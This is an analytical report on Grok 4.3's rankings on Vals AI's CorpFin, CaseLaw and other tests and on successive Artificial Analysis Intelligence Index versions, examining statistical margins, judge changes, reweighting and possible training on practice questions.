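Some of the credit agreements in the test may be public, so Grok 4.3 and its rivals may have been trained on them. DeepLearning.AI's *Vals AI Evaluates Large Language Models on Industry Specific Tasks* described the first CorpFin as using "a public commercial credit agreement", and large American companies often file theirs with the financial regulator. Training on the agreements would probably help the models little, as with the court decisions in CaseLaw v2.

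Vals AI asks each question in three versions, with different amounts of text:

- **Exact pages:** only the pages needed for the answer, usually a few.
- **Shared max context:** about 80 pages that include the answer and fit in every model's context window. They may begin in the middle of the contract.
- **Max fitting context:** as much of the contract as the model can take in, starting from page one.

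The first version mostly tests whether a model understands a clause, and the other two also test whether it can find it. In the third, a model with a small context window may never receive the page it needs. This probably didn't affect the comparison between Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, which each used about 80,000 tokens per question.

In March 2025, Vals AI's *CorpFin (v2) Benchmark* reported that OpenAI's o3 Mini tended to lose track of the question when about 150,000 tokens of contract followed it. On the 80-page version, some larger models without reasoning detected that they had only an excerpt and hedged or refused to answer. Vals AI marked those replies wrong. The small Claude 3.5 Haiku hedged less and came second on that version. A lawyer would probably want to know that pages were missing, so the grading penalizes some caution that would be useful in practice.

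An LLM judge marks the answers, and on 17 November 2025 Vals AI changed the judge from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was no longer available, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores from before the change look about eight points too high compared with current ones. Vals AI reported in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 led with 71.2%, but the August 2026 table gives it 63.05%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning fell from 68% to 60.41%, and DeepSeek R1 from 63.2% to 54.12%. The new judge is the most likely cause, and it explains why a model from early 2025 can appear to have beaten Grok 4.3's 68.53%.

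Both judges were made by Anthropic, which also had models in the ranking. The May results show little sign of favouritism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 61.97% as a contestant, and Claude Opus 4.7 was 2.5 points behind Grok 4.3. Many of the answers are also short facts, which leave less room for a judge's preferences than an essay would.

### Three more correct answers than GPT-5.5

If the three versions count equally, each score is the percentage of 2,574 answers (3 × 858) that were correct. Allowing for rounding, each of the top 20 scores in the August table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 2,574. This is consistent with equal weighting and also suggests that Vals AI ran each version only once.

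The table below shows selected models that were available when xAI made its claim, with their scores from the August table. The costs are minimums because every token is priced at the developer's input rate, which is lower than its output rate.

| Model | Score | Correct answers | Minimum cost per question | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 68.53% | 1,764 | 10 cents | 36 seconds |
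| GPT-5.5 | 68.42% | 1,761 | 40 cents | 23 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.26% | 1,757 | 5 cents | 81 seconds |
| Qwen 3 Max Thinking | 68.03% | 1,751 | 10 cents | 121 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 67.02% | 1,725 | 38 cents | 21 seconds |
| Grok 4 Fast (Reasoning) | 66.90% | 1,722 | 2 cents | 12 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.08% | 1,701 | 65 cents | 18 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.49% | 1,660 | 17 cents | 25 seconds |
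| Grok 4.20 (Reasoning) | 63.67% | 1,639 | 16 cents | 10 seconds |

If the 2,574 answers were independent, the standard error of Grok 4.3's score would be √(0.685 × 0.315/2,574), or 0.9 percentage points. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is about an eighth of that. GPT-5.5's score has the same standard error, so the standard error of the gap would be about 1.3 points.

Even these figures are probably too low, because the test uses the same 858 questions three times. When a benchmark has several parts, Vals AI calculates a standard error for each part and combines them as if they were independent. But a model that gets a question wrong when given only the relevant clause is likely to get it wrong again when the clause appears in 80 pages of text. If a model always got all three versions of a question right or all three wrong, the standard error would be 1.6 points. One confusing contract can also lead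 a model to miss several of the 20 or so questions about it, which adds further uncertainty.

Grok 4.3's lead of three answers is not meaningful, even when the models are compared on the same questions, which can sometimes make a small lead meaningful. At best for Grok 4.3, the models differed on only three answers and it was right on all three. Even then, if the two models were equally good, one of them would be right on all three a quarter of the time. If they differed on more answers, chance would explain a lead of three even more easily.

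NIST's *New Report*, from the US government's standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, so a model can be "first" in two senses. Grok 4.3 did slightly better on Vals AI's fixed set, but this is almost no evidence that it would do better on other loan contracts.

A second run could have reversed the order of Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, even on the same questions. Vals AI ran Grok 4.3 at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that allows some randomness in a model's choice of words. In 2025 Vals AI found that results for OpenAI models varied by 1–2% even at a temperature of zero. If those are percentage points, the variation equals 26 to 51 answers, compared with the three that separated the two models.

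xAI's claim was therefore literally true in May, but the result only shows that Grok 4.3 belonged to a leading group with GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking. Its lead of 4.0 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was probably real, at 1.8 to 3.1 standard errors. So was its gain of 4.9 points over Grok 4.20.

xAI could have made a better argument from price. Grok 4.3 matched GPT-5.5 for about a quarter of the cost, which matters to a lender with thousands of contracts to read. But Kimi K2.5 cost about half as much as Grok 4.3, though it was slower, and xAI's own Grok 4 Fast, from September 2025, scored only 1.6 points lower than Grok 4.3 for about 2 cents a question. All of them got nearly a third of the answers wrong, so someone would still have to check the ones that mattered.

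### From first to eighth

Seven models were ahead of Grok 4.3 by 12 August. Claude Opus 5 had 120 more correct answers, a lead of 4.7 points that is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and two versions of Muse Spark also scored above 70%. Inkling, in seventh place, had one more correct answer than Grok 4.3. Vals AI doesn't date each result in its table, so it is unclear whether Grok 4.3 was still first when xAI repeated its claim on 17 June.

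The ranks make the models look further apart than they are. About four points separate Grok 4.3, in 8th place, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in 37th.

CorpFin separates strong models from weak ones. A late 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 45.92%, and the smallest Llama 3.1 model scored 37.80%. But it tracks general ability poorly among recent models. xAI's later Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 scored 67.41% and 66.16%, both below Grok 4.3. Inkling Small scored 69.62%, above the larger Inkling's 68.57%, and costs less than a third as much per token. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 104 fewer questions correctly than the older GPT-5.5.

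Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that xAI's models got worse at reading contracts. But two newer Grok models didn't visibly improve on the test, so it is a poor guide to which of them is stronger.

### The Excel test that replaced it

On 13 August Vals AI replaced CorpFin with a test of financial modelling in its main ranking, the Vals Index, according to the change log in *Vals Index* (2026). Li and colleagues put the switch in May, but the log is the better source. In May Vals AI dropped its case law test from the index and updated a different finance test, which may explain the mistake. CorpFin was therefore still part of the index when xAI advertised its first place in May and June. Vals AI has since stopped running CorpFin on new models, describing it as saturated.

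The new test, described in Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), is much closer to what people usually mean by corporate finance. A model receives a business scenario and source files and has to build a complete workbook, for example to forecast a company's results or calculate what a takeover is worth. Vals AI estimates that each workbook would take a human expert at least five hours. The private test set has 51 of these tasks.

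| Model | CorpFin v2 | Excel Modeling Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.19% | 73.56% |
| Inkling Small | 69.62% | 31.76% |
| Inkling | 68.57% | 38.36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.53% | 18.39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.42% | 64.54% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.26% | 28.47% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67.41% | 52.91% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.16% | 62.73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.38% | 72.34% |

Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 tied on CorpFin, which tests reading loan contracts, but were 46 points apart on building Excel models, where Grok 4.3 came 72nd of 77. The three Groks finished in the opposite order on the two tests, and so did the two Inklings. These are different skills, so the Excel results don't make CorpFin a bad test of reading. But a bank that chose Grok 4.3 to build valuation models because it ranked first in "corporate finance" would have picked one of the weakest models on the list for that job.

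Calling CorpFin "saturated" is as debatable as it was for CaseLaw v2, since the best score rose by almost five points between May and August. The test could still measure progress when Vals AI retired it, unless most of Claude Opus 5's misses were due to faulty or disputable answer keys.

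## How did Grok 4.3 do on Vals AI's other tests, and why were law and finance different?

Grok 4.3 did much worse on most of Vals AI's other tests than on CaseLaw and CorpFin. It ranks fairly high on tests that require a single answer, such as LegalBench (32nd of 151), but low on those that require many steps with tools, such as financial research (67th of 81). The kind of task explains most of this contrast, but not why Grok 4.3 scored 25 points higher than Grok 4.20 on case law. The published results are consistent with several possible causes of that gain.

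### Weak mathematics and coding at launch

Vals AI published its first results on 30 April, the day the API opened. Besides reporting the two first places, it said the model had improved in some areas of coding but was still weak on general coding tasks, as VentureBeat reported. It also wrote that Grok 4.3 "struggles with difficult math problems" and scored 11% on ProofBench.

The Decoder added that the model came 13th but didn't name the ranking. It was most likely the ProofBench ranking, because The Decoder linked the result to harder mathematics and VentureBeat named ProofBench when reporting the same finding.

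Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests whether a model can prove theorems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. One published problem requires a continuous function that shrinks to zero so slowly that no positive power of it has a finite integral. The function 1/log(x + 2) works, but the accepted Lean proof is 66 lines long. The model has 40 turns to search a library of known results, test code and submit a proof, with no partial credit. The private set has 100 problems, so Grok 4.3 proved 11 of them.

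That score may partly reflect a failure to submit answers. Vals AI found that many models use up their 40 turns without submitting anything. DeepSeek V4 proved nearly everything it submitted, but it submitted so rarely that it scored only 16% on the current version. It is unclear how often Grok 4.3 submitted an answer.

ProofBench was hard in April, but by 29 October three Claude models and AlephProver, a specialised proof system, had scored 100% on version 1.1. Grok 4.5 scored 31%. Vals AI says that scores on this version aren't comparable with those on earlier versions, so the 11% can't be placed in the current table.

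### The Vals Index

The Vals Index is the company's overall score, a weighted average meant to reflect the size of different industries in the US economy. In April it combined five tests, according to *LLM Benchmarks*, a site that merges several rankings. CorpFin and Finance Agent covered finance, CaseLaw covered law, and SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2 covered coding.

Vals AI's change log lists law's weight at that time as 0.3 out of 3.7. The remaining 3.4 matches the weights in later formulas, which are 2.0 for finance and 1.4 for coding. If the two finance tests counted equally, CorpFin made up 27% of the Index and CaseLaw 8%, so the tests on which Grok 4.3 ranked first made up more than a third of the Index.

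On 4 May, one day before xAI advertised the rankings, Vals AI dropped CaseLaw from the Index because it considered the test saturated. It added Vibe Code Bench, in which a model builds a complete application, and gave it half of the coding weight. The change moved the Index away from Grok 4.3's strengths, but Vals AI applied it to every model.

Grok 4.3 isn't in the current Vals Index table. The closest published equivalent is its score of 43.29% on Vals AI's *Vals Multimodal Index* (2026), dated 11 August, which put it 29th of 33. That index used version 1.2 of the Vals Index plus two tests that involve images, Mortgage Tax and SAGE. In SAGE, a model grades handwritten mathematics.

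Vals AI's profile of Grok 4.3 also shows an overall accuracy of 48.28%. This is probably an average across tests rather than a Vals Index score, since the 20 test scores on the page average 48.5%. Vals AI's *Grok 4.5* lists that model's score as 44.72% and labels it as the Vals Index. Comparing the two figures would make Grok 4.5 look worse than Grok 4.3, although it beat Grok 4.3 by 20 points on the August multimodal index.

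At launch, Grok 4.3 cost an average of 38 cents per Index task and took 584 seconds (nearly ten minutes). On the August index, it cost 50 cents and took less than six minutes. Grok was again much cheaper than GPT-5.5, which scored 68.07% on that index for $3.32. But several other models matched Grok 4.3's score for less money, which none had done on Artificial Analysis's index. Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, scored 52.19% for 29 cents and was also faster, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 scored 52.77% for 3 cents.

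### Later rankings

The rankings below are from November 2026 and include many models released after Grok 4.3. The older model's scores come from Vals AI's *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* (2026).

| Test | Task | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.3 | Rank of Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 88.64% | 91.41% | 22nd of 138 |
| LegalBench | Answer legal reasoning questions | 77.74% | 84.46% | 32nd of 151 |
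| LiveCodeBench | Solve self-contained programming problems | 84.27% | 84.49% | 39th of 143 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 86.25% | 85.84% | 53rd of 138 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 72.20% | 71.40% | 57th of 88 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Complete jobs by typing commands | 44.20% | 41.95% | 66th of 75 |
| Finance Agent v2 | Research questions about company filings | 28.49% | 37.73% | 67th of 81 |
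| Legal Research Bench | Research questions about US law | 13.94% | 15.38% | 77th of 95 |

Three of the test names are inferred. The SWE-bench score has a margin of 2.02 points, which is consistent with the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench names are inferred from the scores' positions in a list that seems to be alphabetical. Terminal-Bench is the least certain of the three.

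The two Groks scored within the margin of error of each other on all three coding tests. Artificial Analysis similarly found no difference between them on its own version of Terminal-Bench.

Grok 4.3 gained 9 points on the finance agent test but still ranked low. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* describes the work as an entry-level analyst's. A model has to find the right company filing, apply the right financial convention and carry exact figures through several steps. The leader, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.40% at a cost of $4.38 per test.

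### Single answers and longer tasks

Grok 4.3 ranked in the top 40% on every test in the table that asks for a single answer, and in the bottom 40% on every test that requires a series of steps. This difference mattered more than the subject. In law, it came first on CaseLaw, where the court decisions are supplied with the question, and 77th on Legal Research Bench, where the model must find them. In coding, it did better on self-contained problems than on repairing real software.

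The ranks exaggerate the contrast because the older tests include more weak models. LegalBench had 67 entries in May 2025, according to Vals AI. If none of those models beat Grok 4.3, it ranks 32nd of about 85 among the newer ones, which is much less impressive than 32nd of 151.

A comparison with GPT-5.5 alone avoids this problem. CorpFin made up 18% of the August multimodal index, and the two models tied on it. On the remaining tests, Grok 4.3 would average about 38% and GPT-5.5 about 68%, assuming that the index's smaller sample of CorpFin questions gave similar scores to the full test. About two-thirds of the remaining weight comes from financial research and coding with tools, and the other third from the two tests with images, so tool use may not explain the whole gap.

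The same reversal was visible at launch. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) listed the top five models on 4 May, and Grok 4.3 wasn't among them. DeepSeek V4 was fourth, although it scored 7 points lower than Grok 4.3 on CorpFin.

Grok 4.3 solved 98% of the simulated support calls on τ²-Bench Telecom, which require many tool calls, and made a large gain on the office tasks in GDPval-AA, so tool use itself is not the obstacle. The model seems to do best when it has the information in front of it or a written procedure to follow. It has neither in Finance Agent, Legal Research Bench or the vending machine business, where it did nothing for days.

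This explains Grok 4.3's high rankings on document tests, but not its first places. LegalBench also requires single answers, and at least some of the 31 models ranked above Grok 4.3 on it are older.

 

### Earlier Grok models

Earlier Grok models also ranked high on these two tests. In 2025, Vals AI ranked Grok 4 second of 45 on CorpFin and third of 28 on CaseLaw, and Grok 4 Fast came third on CorpFin that September. In Vals AI's final CorpFin table, six of the top 25 entries are Grok models. Anthropic also has six, while OpenAI and Google have one each.

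The other five Groks in that group average 66.5%, two points below Grok 4.3. A typical Grok model would therefore have finished close to the top in May, and a little luck or a small improvement could have put it first.

But Grok 4 also did well outside document work, coming first of 13 on problems from a programming olympiad, third of 16 on SWE-bench and first of 54 on GPQA. Its weak spot was tax, where it came 43rd of 62 on one test and 30th of 35 on another. And when Vals AI first tested Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model struggled on private tests, including the first version of CaseLaw.

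xAI kept its place on the document tests but fell far behind in coding, mostly because other developers improved much more in coding between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3. On SWE-bench, xAI's score rose from 58.6% to 71.4%, but its rank fell from 3rd of 16 to 57th of 88. On CorpFin, Grok 4.3 scored only 2.5 points more than Grok 4 but took first place because other developers had hardly improved either.

Grok 4.20 doesn't fit the family pattern. It came 43rd on CorpFin, 38th of 54 on CaseLaw and 109th of 151 on LegalBench. VentureBeat suggested that "always-on reasoning" explains Grok 4.3's later jump in law. Reasoning does help on CorpFin, where Grok 4 Fast scored 66.90% with it and 58.39% without it. But Vals AI tested Grok 4.20 with reasoning too, so turning it on can't explain the difference between the two models.

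### Training on similar questions

Vals AI sells 340 CorpFin practice questions, covering 17 different agreements, which buyers may use to "evaluate and improve your own models". A developer could therefore train on them without breaking any rule. There is no evidence that xAI trained on them or on the similar set for CaseLaw.

Grok 4.3 gained 25 points over Grok 4.20 on CaseLaw, compared with 6.7 on LegalBench, 4.9 on CorpFin and 1.4 on Legal Research Bench. The size of the CaseLaw gain is the main reason to consider whether Grok 4.3 was trained on questions in that test's form. Ordinary training on legal documents could also produce this pattern, and would make sense for a company that wants law firms as customers.

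Grok 4.20 may also have had a fault that Grok 4.3 corrected, such as paraphrasing when the question asked for exact excerpts. Grok 4.20's CaseLaw score was unusually poor, 11 points below the older Grok 4's. Grok 4.3 scored 13.5 points above Grok 4, which is still a large gain but a less surprising one.

Grok 4.3's gain on LegalBench, about ten times its standard error, suggests that at least part of its improvement in law was general. Training on the CaseLaw set that Vals AI sells wouldn't explain that gain, though xAI could also have trained on LegalBench, which is public. On CorpFin, Grok 4.3 was only slightly ahead of related models, so there is little to explain.

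### Chance, and how to test the explanations

Chance matters most for the exact ranks. Grok 4.3 took both of its first places by margins small enough to be luck, and xAI chose which of some 20 results to advertise. The best ranks in a set that size tend to be partly lucky. But luck can't explain Grok 4.3's 46-point deficit against GPT-5.5 on Excel modelling or its 25-point gain on CaseLaw.

Vals AI could check whether Grok 4.3 was trained on the questions it sells by running the model and its rivals on both the 340 sold questions and the 858 hidden ones. If only Grok 4.3 did much better on the sold set, it was probably trained on those questions. Equal scores on the two sets would be weaker evidence that xAI hadn't trained it for the test, because xAI could have written its own training questions in the same style. New questions about the same contracts, in a different format, would help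 detect that.

Vals AI could test the effect of the task by asking the same legal questions twice, once with the decisions supplied and once with only a search tool. A much larger drop for Grok 4.3 than for GPT-5.5 would confirm that finding the material is its weakness. Separate scores for the three versions of CorpFin would also show whether Grok 4.3 is better at understanding a clause or at finding it in a long contract.

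Retesting on a new set of Canadian decisions would show how much of the CaseLaw lead was luck. Including Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 would also show whether Grok models in general are strong in case law. The quickest check, which needs no new tests, would be for Vals AI to read Grok 4.20's wrong answers on CaseLaw and count how many had the right content in the wrong form.

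## Why does the same model now score 25 instead of 53?

Grok 4.3 now scores 25 because Artificial Analysis has replaced much of the Intelligence Index with harder tests. The model scored 53 on version 4.0, 38 on version 4.1 (June 2026) and 25 on version 4.3 (September). These are three different scales, so the fall doesn't show that the model got worse. On version 4.3, a score of 53 was enough for first place. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) still listed Grok 4.3 at 53.2 on 7 June, nine days before version 4.1 came out.

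Some models lost much more than others, though. In June, Grok 4.3 dropped 15 points and GPT-5.5 only 5, mainly because Grok 4.3 did poorly on the new agentic tests. Its drop in September was about as large as other models'.

### Version 4.1

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 on 16 June as a shift towards agentic work. It removed one test, replaced three with newer versions and changed the weights. The version 4.0 weights below are reconstructed.

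| Version 4.0 | Weight | Version 4.1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 16.7% | GDPval-AA v2 | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 16.7% | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 8.3% | τ³-Bench Banking | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5% | Unchanged | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | 12.5% | Accuracy | 8% |
| | | Non-hallucination rate | 4% |
| SciCode | 8.3% | Unchanged | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 6.25% | Unchanged | 6% |
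| AA-LCR | 6.25% | Unchanged | 6% |
| CritPt | 6.25% | Unchanged | 6% |
| IFBench | 6.25% | Removed | – |

Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, the source of xAI's instruction-following claim, because it was saturated. The three agentic tests at the top of the table now make up 50% of the Index, up from 42%.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, about twice as many as Terminal-Bench Hard, so luck affects scores less. It also allows models 250 rounds of commands and has no token limit, whereas Terminal-Bench Hard stopped them after 100 rounds or 1 million input tokens, according to the Artificial Analysis methodology page.

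GDPval-AA v2 uses the same office tasks as before, but it has a panel of judges and a new rating baseline, with 1000 now representing the work of human experts. GPT-5.5's rating fell from 1776 to 1531, although the model hadn't changed. If Artificial Analysis still converts ratings to percentages in the same way, that 245-point drop takes 12 percentage points off the test result and 2.5 points off the Index. Part of every model's fall in June therefore came from relabelling the scale.

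### From phone support to banking

τ³-Bench Banking replaced the test behind xAI's tool-calling claim. Its authors include Victor Barres, the first author of the τ²-Bench paper, and it again puts the model in the role of a customer service agent, this time for a financial technology company.

The main difference is that the agent no longer receives a short policy, as it did in the telecom test. It now has to search a large, unstructured collection of documents and then carry out several steps with tools, as Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* describes. An agent can use every tool correctly and still fail because it relied on the wrong document. Grok 4.3's low ranks on Vals AI's research tests suggest that it is poorly suited to this kind of task.

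The banking test was hard for every model at first. In July, xAI's Grok 4.5 had the best score, 33%, and GPT-5.5 had 31%. Several models had scored above 97% on the telecom test.

Scores then rose quickly. Grok 4.6 reached 50.7% in August, and the current leader, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, has 51.3%. Some of that rise may be due to better grading. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a version of the test that fixed errors in how it marked agents that ran into trouble and recovered. The same update, version 4.1.1 of the Index, introduced a newer model to grade three other tests. Most models' Index scores changed by less than a point, and Grok 4.3 stayed at 38.

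### Why Grok 4.3 lost more than its rivals in June

| Model | Version 4.0 (7 June) | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −12 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.2 | 38 | −15 |

The first column of scores comes from MEO Advisors and most of the second from the version 4.1 announcement. Grok 4.3's score of 38 is calculated from Artificial Analysis's July report that Grok 4.5 scored 54, 16 points higher than Grok 4.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from about 2 points behind Grok 4.3 to 6 points ahead, although neither model had changed.

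Losing the two tests behind xAI's claims, τ²-Bench Telecom and IFBench, accounts for about 6 points of Grok 4.3's 15-point fall. Together, the two tests had supplied 13.2 of its 53.2 points, a quarter of the total from 15% of the weight. If Artificial Analysis had deleted both and changed nothing else, the remaining eight tests would have given Grok 4.3 a score of (53.2 − 13.2)/0.854, or about 47.

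But GPT-5.5 would have lost points too. If it had scored 5 percentage points below Grok 4.3 on both tests, deleting them would have lowered its Index score by about 4 points. The deletions would then explain only about 2 of the 10 points by which the gap between the models grew. Nearly every good model scored high on these tests, so Grok 4.3's lead on them added little to its Index score.

A smaller change also lowered Grok 4.3's score. Version 4.0 apparently gave equal weight to the two parts of AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge and avoiding false answers. Version 4.1 counts knowledge twice as much. Grok 4.3 answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.5 but declined to answer far more often, so the new weights lowered its score by 1.1 points and raised GPT-5.5's by 0.7. This accounts for another 1.8 points of the wider gap.

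Most of the rest must come from the three replacement tests. The published figures are enough to estimate Grok 4.3's combined score on them, but not its score on each. Its April results on the six unchanged tests are worth 23.5 points at the new weights, assuming it scored about 8% on CritPt, as its old total implies. That leaves 14.5 points from the replacements, which make up half the Index, so Grok 4.3 averaged about 29% on them. It had averaged 58% on the four tests that they and the new weights displaced.

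GPT-5.5 got about as many points, 14.6, from only two of the three. Its 31% in banking added 4.3 points and its office-work rating added 10.3.

Grok 4.3 can't have scored above 33% in banking, the best result in July, so it earned at most 4.6 points from that test. It had earned 8.1 from the telecom test, which carried a much lower weight. Vals AI appears to have measured Grok 4.3 at 42% on the previous release of the terminal test. If it did about as well on version 2.1, it earned roughly 6.7 points there and about 8 from banking and office work combined. On those two tests alone, it would have been nearly 7 points behind GPT-5.5.

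The June change therefore exposed a real weakness that Grok 4.3 already had in April. The old Index gave less weight to the kind of work Grok 4.3 was bad at, and the only customer service test in that Index supplied the procedure in advance.

### Versions 4.2 and 4.3

Artificial Analysis made two more changes in September, ahead of a larger revision planned as version 5. It said it had held back updates to keep the Index stable while several companies released major models, but that progress had become too fast for it to keep waiting (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

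Version 4.2, announced on 4 September, dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated. Grok 4.3 had scored 90% on it, so the model lost another test on which it did well. The new version also added two harder tests. AA-Briefcase, with 15% of the weight, consists of tasks from multi-week business projects with thousands of files, such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. GDP.pdf, with 10%, consists of questions about long professional documents.

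Scores on GDP.pdf are very low because a model must meet every criterion for a task to get any credit. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, an average of nearly 13 per task. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about a quarter of the tasks (0.9^12.75). The best score in September was GPT-6 Astra's 33.2%.

The company also said it wanted to "prevent gaming", meaning to make it harder for developers to train models for the tests. It doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. Version 4.3 of the index raised this to 45%, according to Artificial Analysis, by replacing the banking test with AutomationBench-AA. This test has 657 private tasks in simulated business software, such as updating a sales record and notifying a colleague. A model can get partial credit for a task, but gets nothing if it breaks one of the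 task's rules.

Version 4.3 also moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is much harder than 2.1. Grok 4.6 had scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in August. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Grok 4.5 scored 11%.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs Grok 4.3* gives Grok 4.3 a score of 25 on this Index. At the new weights, the model's April scores on the five older tests would earn about 19.5 points. That would leave 5 or 6 points from the five newer tests, which make up the other half of the Index, for an average of around 11% on those tests. This estimate is rough because Artificial Analysis had regraded some of the older tests. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra earned nearly 13 points from just three of the newer tests.

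Even so, Grok 4.3's second drop was similar to other models'. Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, Grok 4.3 lost 13 points, Claude Opus 5 lost 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 14. MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 42 on version 4.1 to 26. Grok 4.3 lost a larger share of its score than the leaders, about a third compared with less than a quarter for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the gap between those two models hardly changed, going from 23 points on version 4.1.1 to 22 on version 4.3.

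This is weak evidence against the idea that training for public tests had inflated Grok 4.3's earlier scores more than its rivals'. If it had, the gap should have grown as the private share more than doubled. The June drop doesn't support the idea much either, because the banking questions were public too. Neither comparison is conclusive, because too many things changed at once.

The effect of turning off Grok 4.3's reasoning also depends on the index version. Doing so lowered its score by 22 points on version 4.0, 13 on version 4.1.1 and 10 on version 4.3. The removal of IFBench explains about 2 points of the change from 22 to 13, because the model's score on that test fell by a third of the scale without reasoning.

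Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3* lists a score of 36 for Grok 4.3 at low reasoning effort on version 4.1.1 of the Index, only 2 points below high effort. That is hard to reconcile with the first version of GDPval-AA, where low effort was 371 rating points worse, a gap that would by itself lower the Index score by 3.7 points. The low-effort score may be an estimate, so customers who use the default setting on Amazon Bedrock shouldn't rely on it.

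### Version 5

Version 5 followed in October and kept little of the Index on which Grok 4.3 had scored 53. Six of the ten tests in version 4.0 are gone, including GDPval-AA, which accounted for most of Grok 4.3's gain over Grok 4.20. The other four remain in revised, mostly harder forms. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability now each make up a quarter of the score.

The two largest additions each make up 15% of the weight. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model can change real open-source software in ways the project's maintainers would accept. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks from fields such as the life sciences and engineering. Tests with private questions or answers now make up about 60% of the weight, if FrontierCode is counted.

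Grok 4.3 appears to have no score on version 5 of the Index. Its profile on the Artificial Analysis site gives prices and speeds for all four reasoning settings but no Index score. Artificial Analysis marks the model as deprecated because xAI has released newer ones, and recommends Grok 4.6 instead. The model's 25 on version 4.3 of the Index is therefore probably its last Index score.

### Newer models

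Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 also helped push Grok 4.3 down the rankings, from eighth place in April to 12th on the 7 June list from MEO Advisors. The Index was still on version 4.0 then, so changes to the tests did not cause this drop.

The pace picked up in July. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 on version 4.1, up from two in early June. xAI was one of the six, with Grok 4.5.

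The table shows how the later Groks and other leading models scored on each version. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Model | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1.1 | 4.3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 53 | 38 | 38 | 25 | – |
| Grok 4.5 | – | 54 | 56 | – | – |
| Grok 4.6 | – | – | 61 | 44 | 31 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | – | – | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 61 | 47 | – |
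| Kimi K3 | – | 57 | – | 44 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 60 | 62 | 50 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 63 | 51 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | – | 53 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 53 | – |

Grok 4.6's score of 44 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Kimi K3*, which uses version 4.3.2 of the index, a minor revision. The scores in the last column come from *SpaceXAI*, Artificial Analysis' page on the developer, which doesn't name the index version beside them. That version must be later than 4.3.2, because Grok 4.6 scores 31 there even at a higher reasoning setting.

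Version 4.1.1 is the best version for measuring xAI's progress because three xAI models have scores on it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 scored 5 points above Grok 4.5 and 23 above Grok 4.3, all within four months. Comparing the headline scores, 53 for Grok 4.3 in April and 35 for Grok 4.7 on the newest version, would wrongly suggest that xAI's models had become much worse.

Sites that copy the scores can easily cause this mistake by showing an old score beside a new one. Raschka (2026), whose website republishes the Index, stores the date of each copy for this reason. Readers can work out the version from the date because Artificial Analysis publishes its history of changes.

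Both effects also made Grok 4.3 less competitive on price. On version 4.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at 4 cents per task, while Grok 4.3 scored 38 at about 15 cents. DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored lower than Grok 4.3 on version 4.0, so the new tests caused at least part of that reversal. By September, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had scored 38 on version 4.3 at 18 cents per task, compared with 25 at 17 cents for Grok 4.3.
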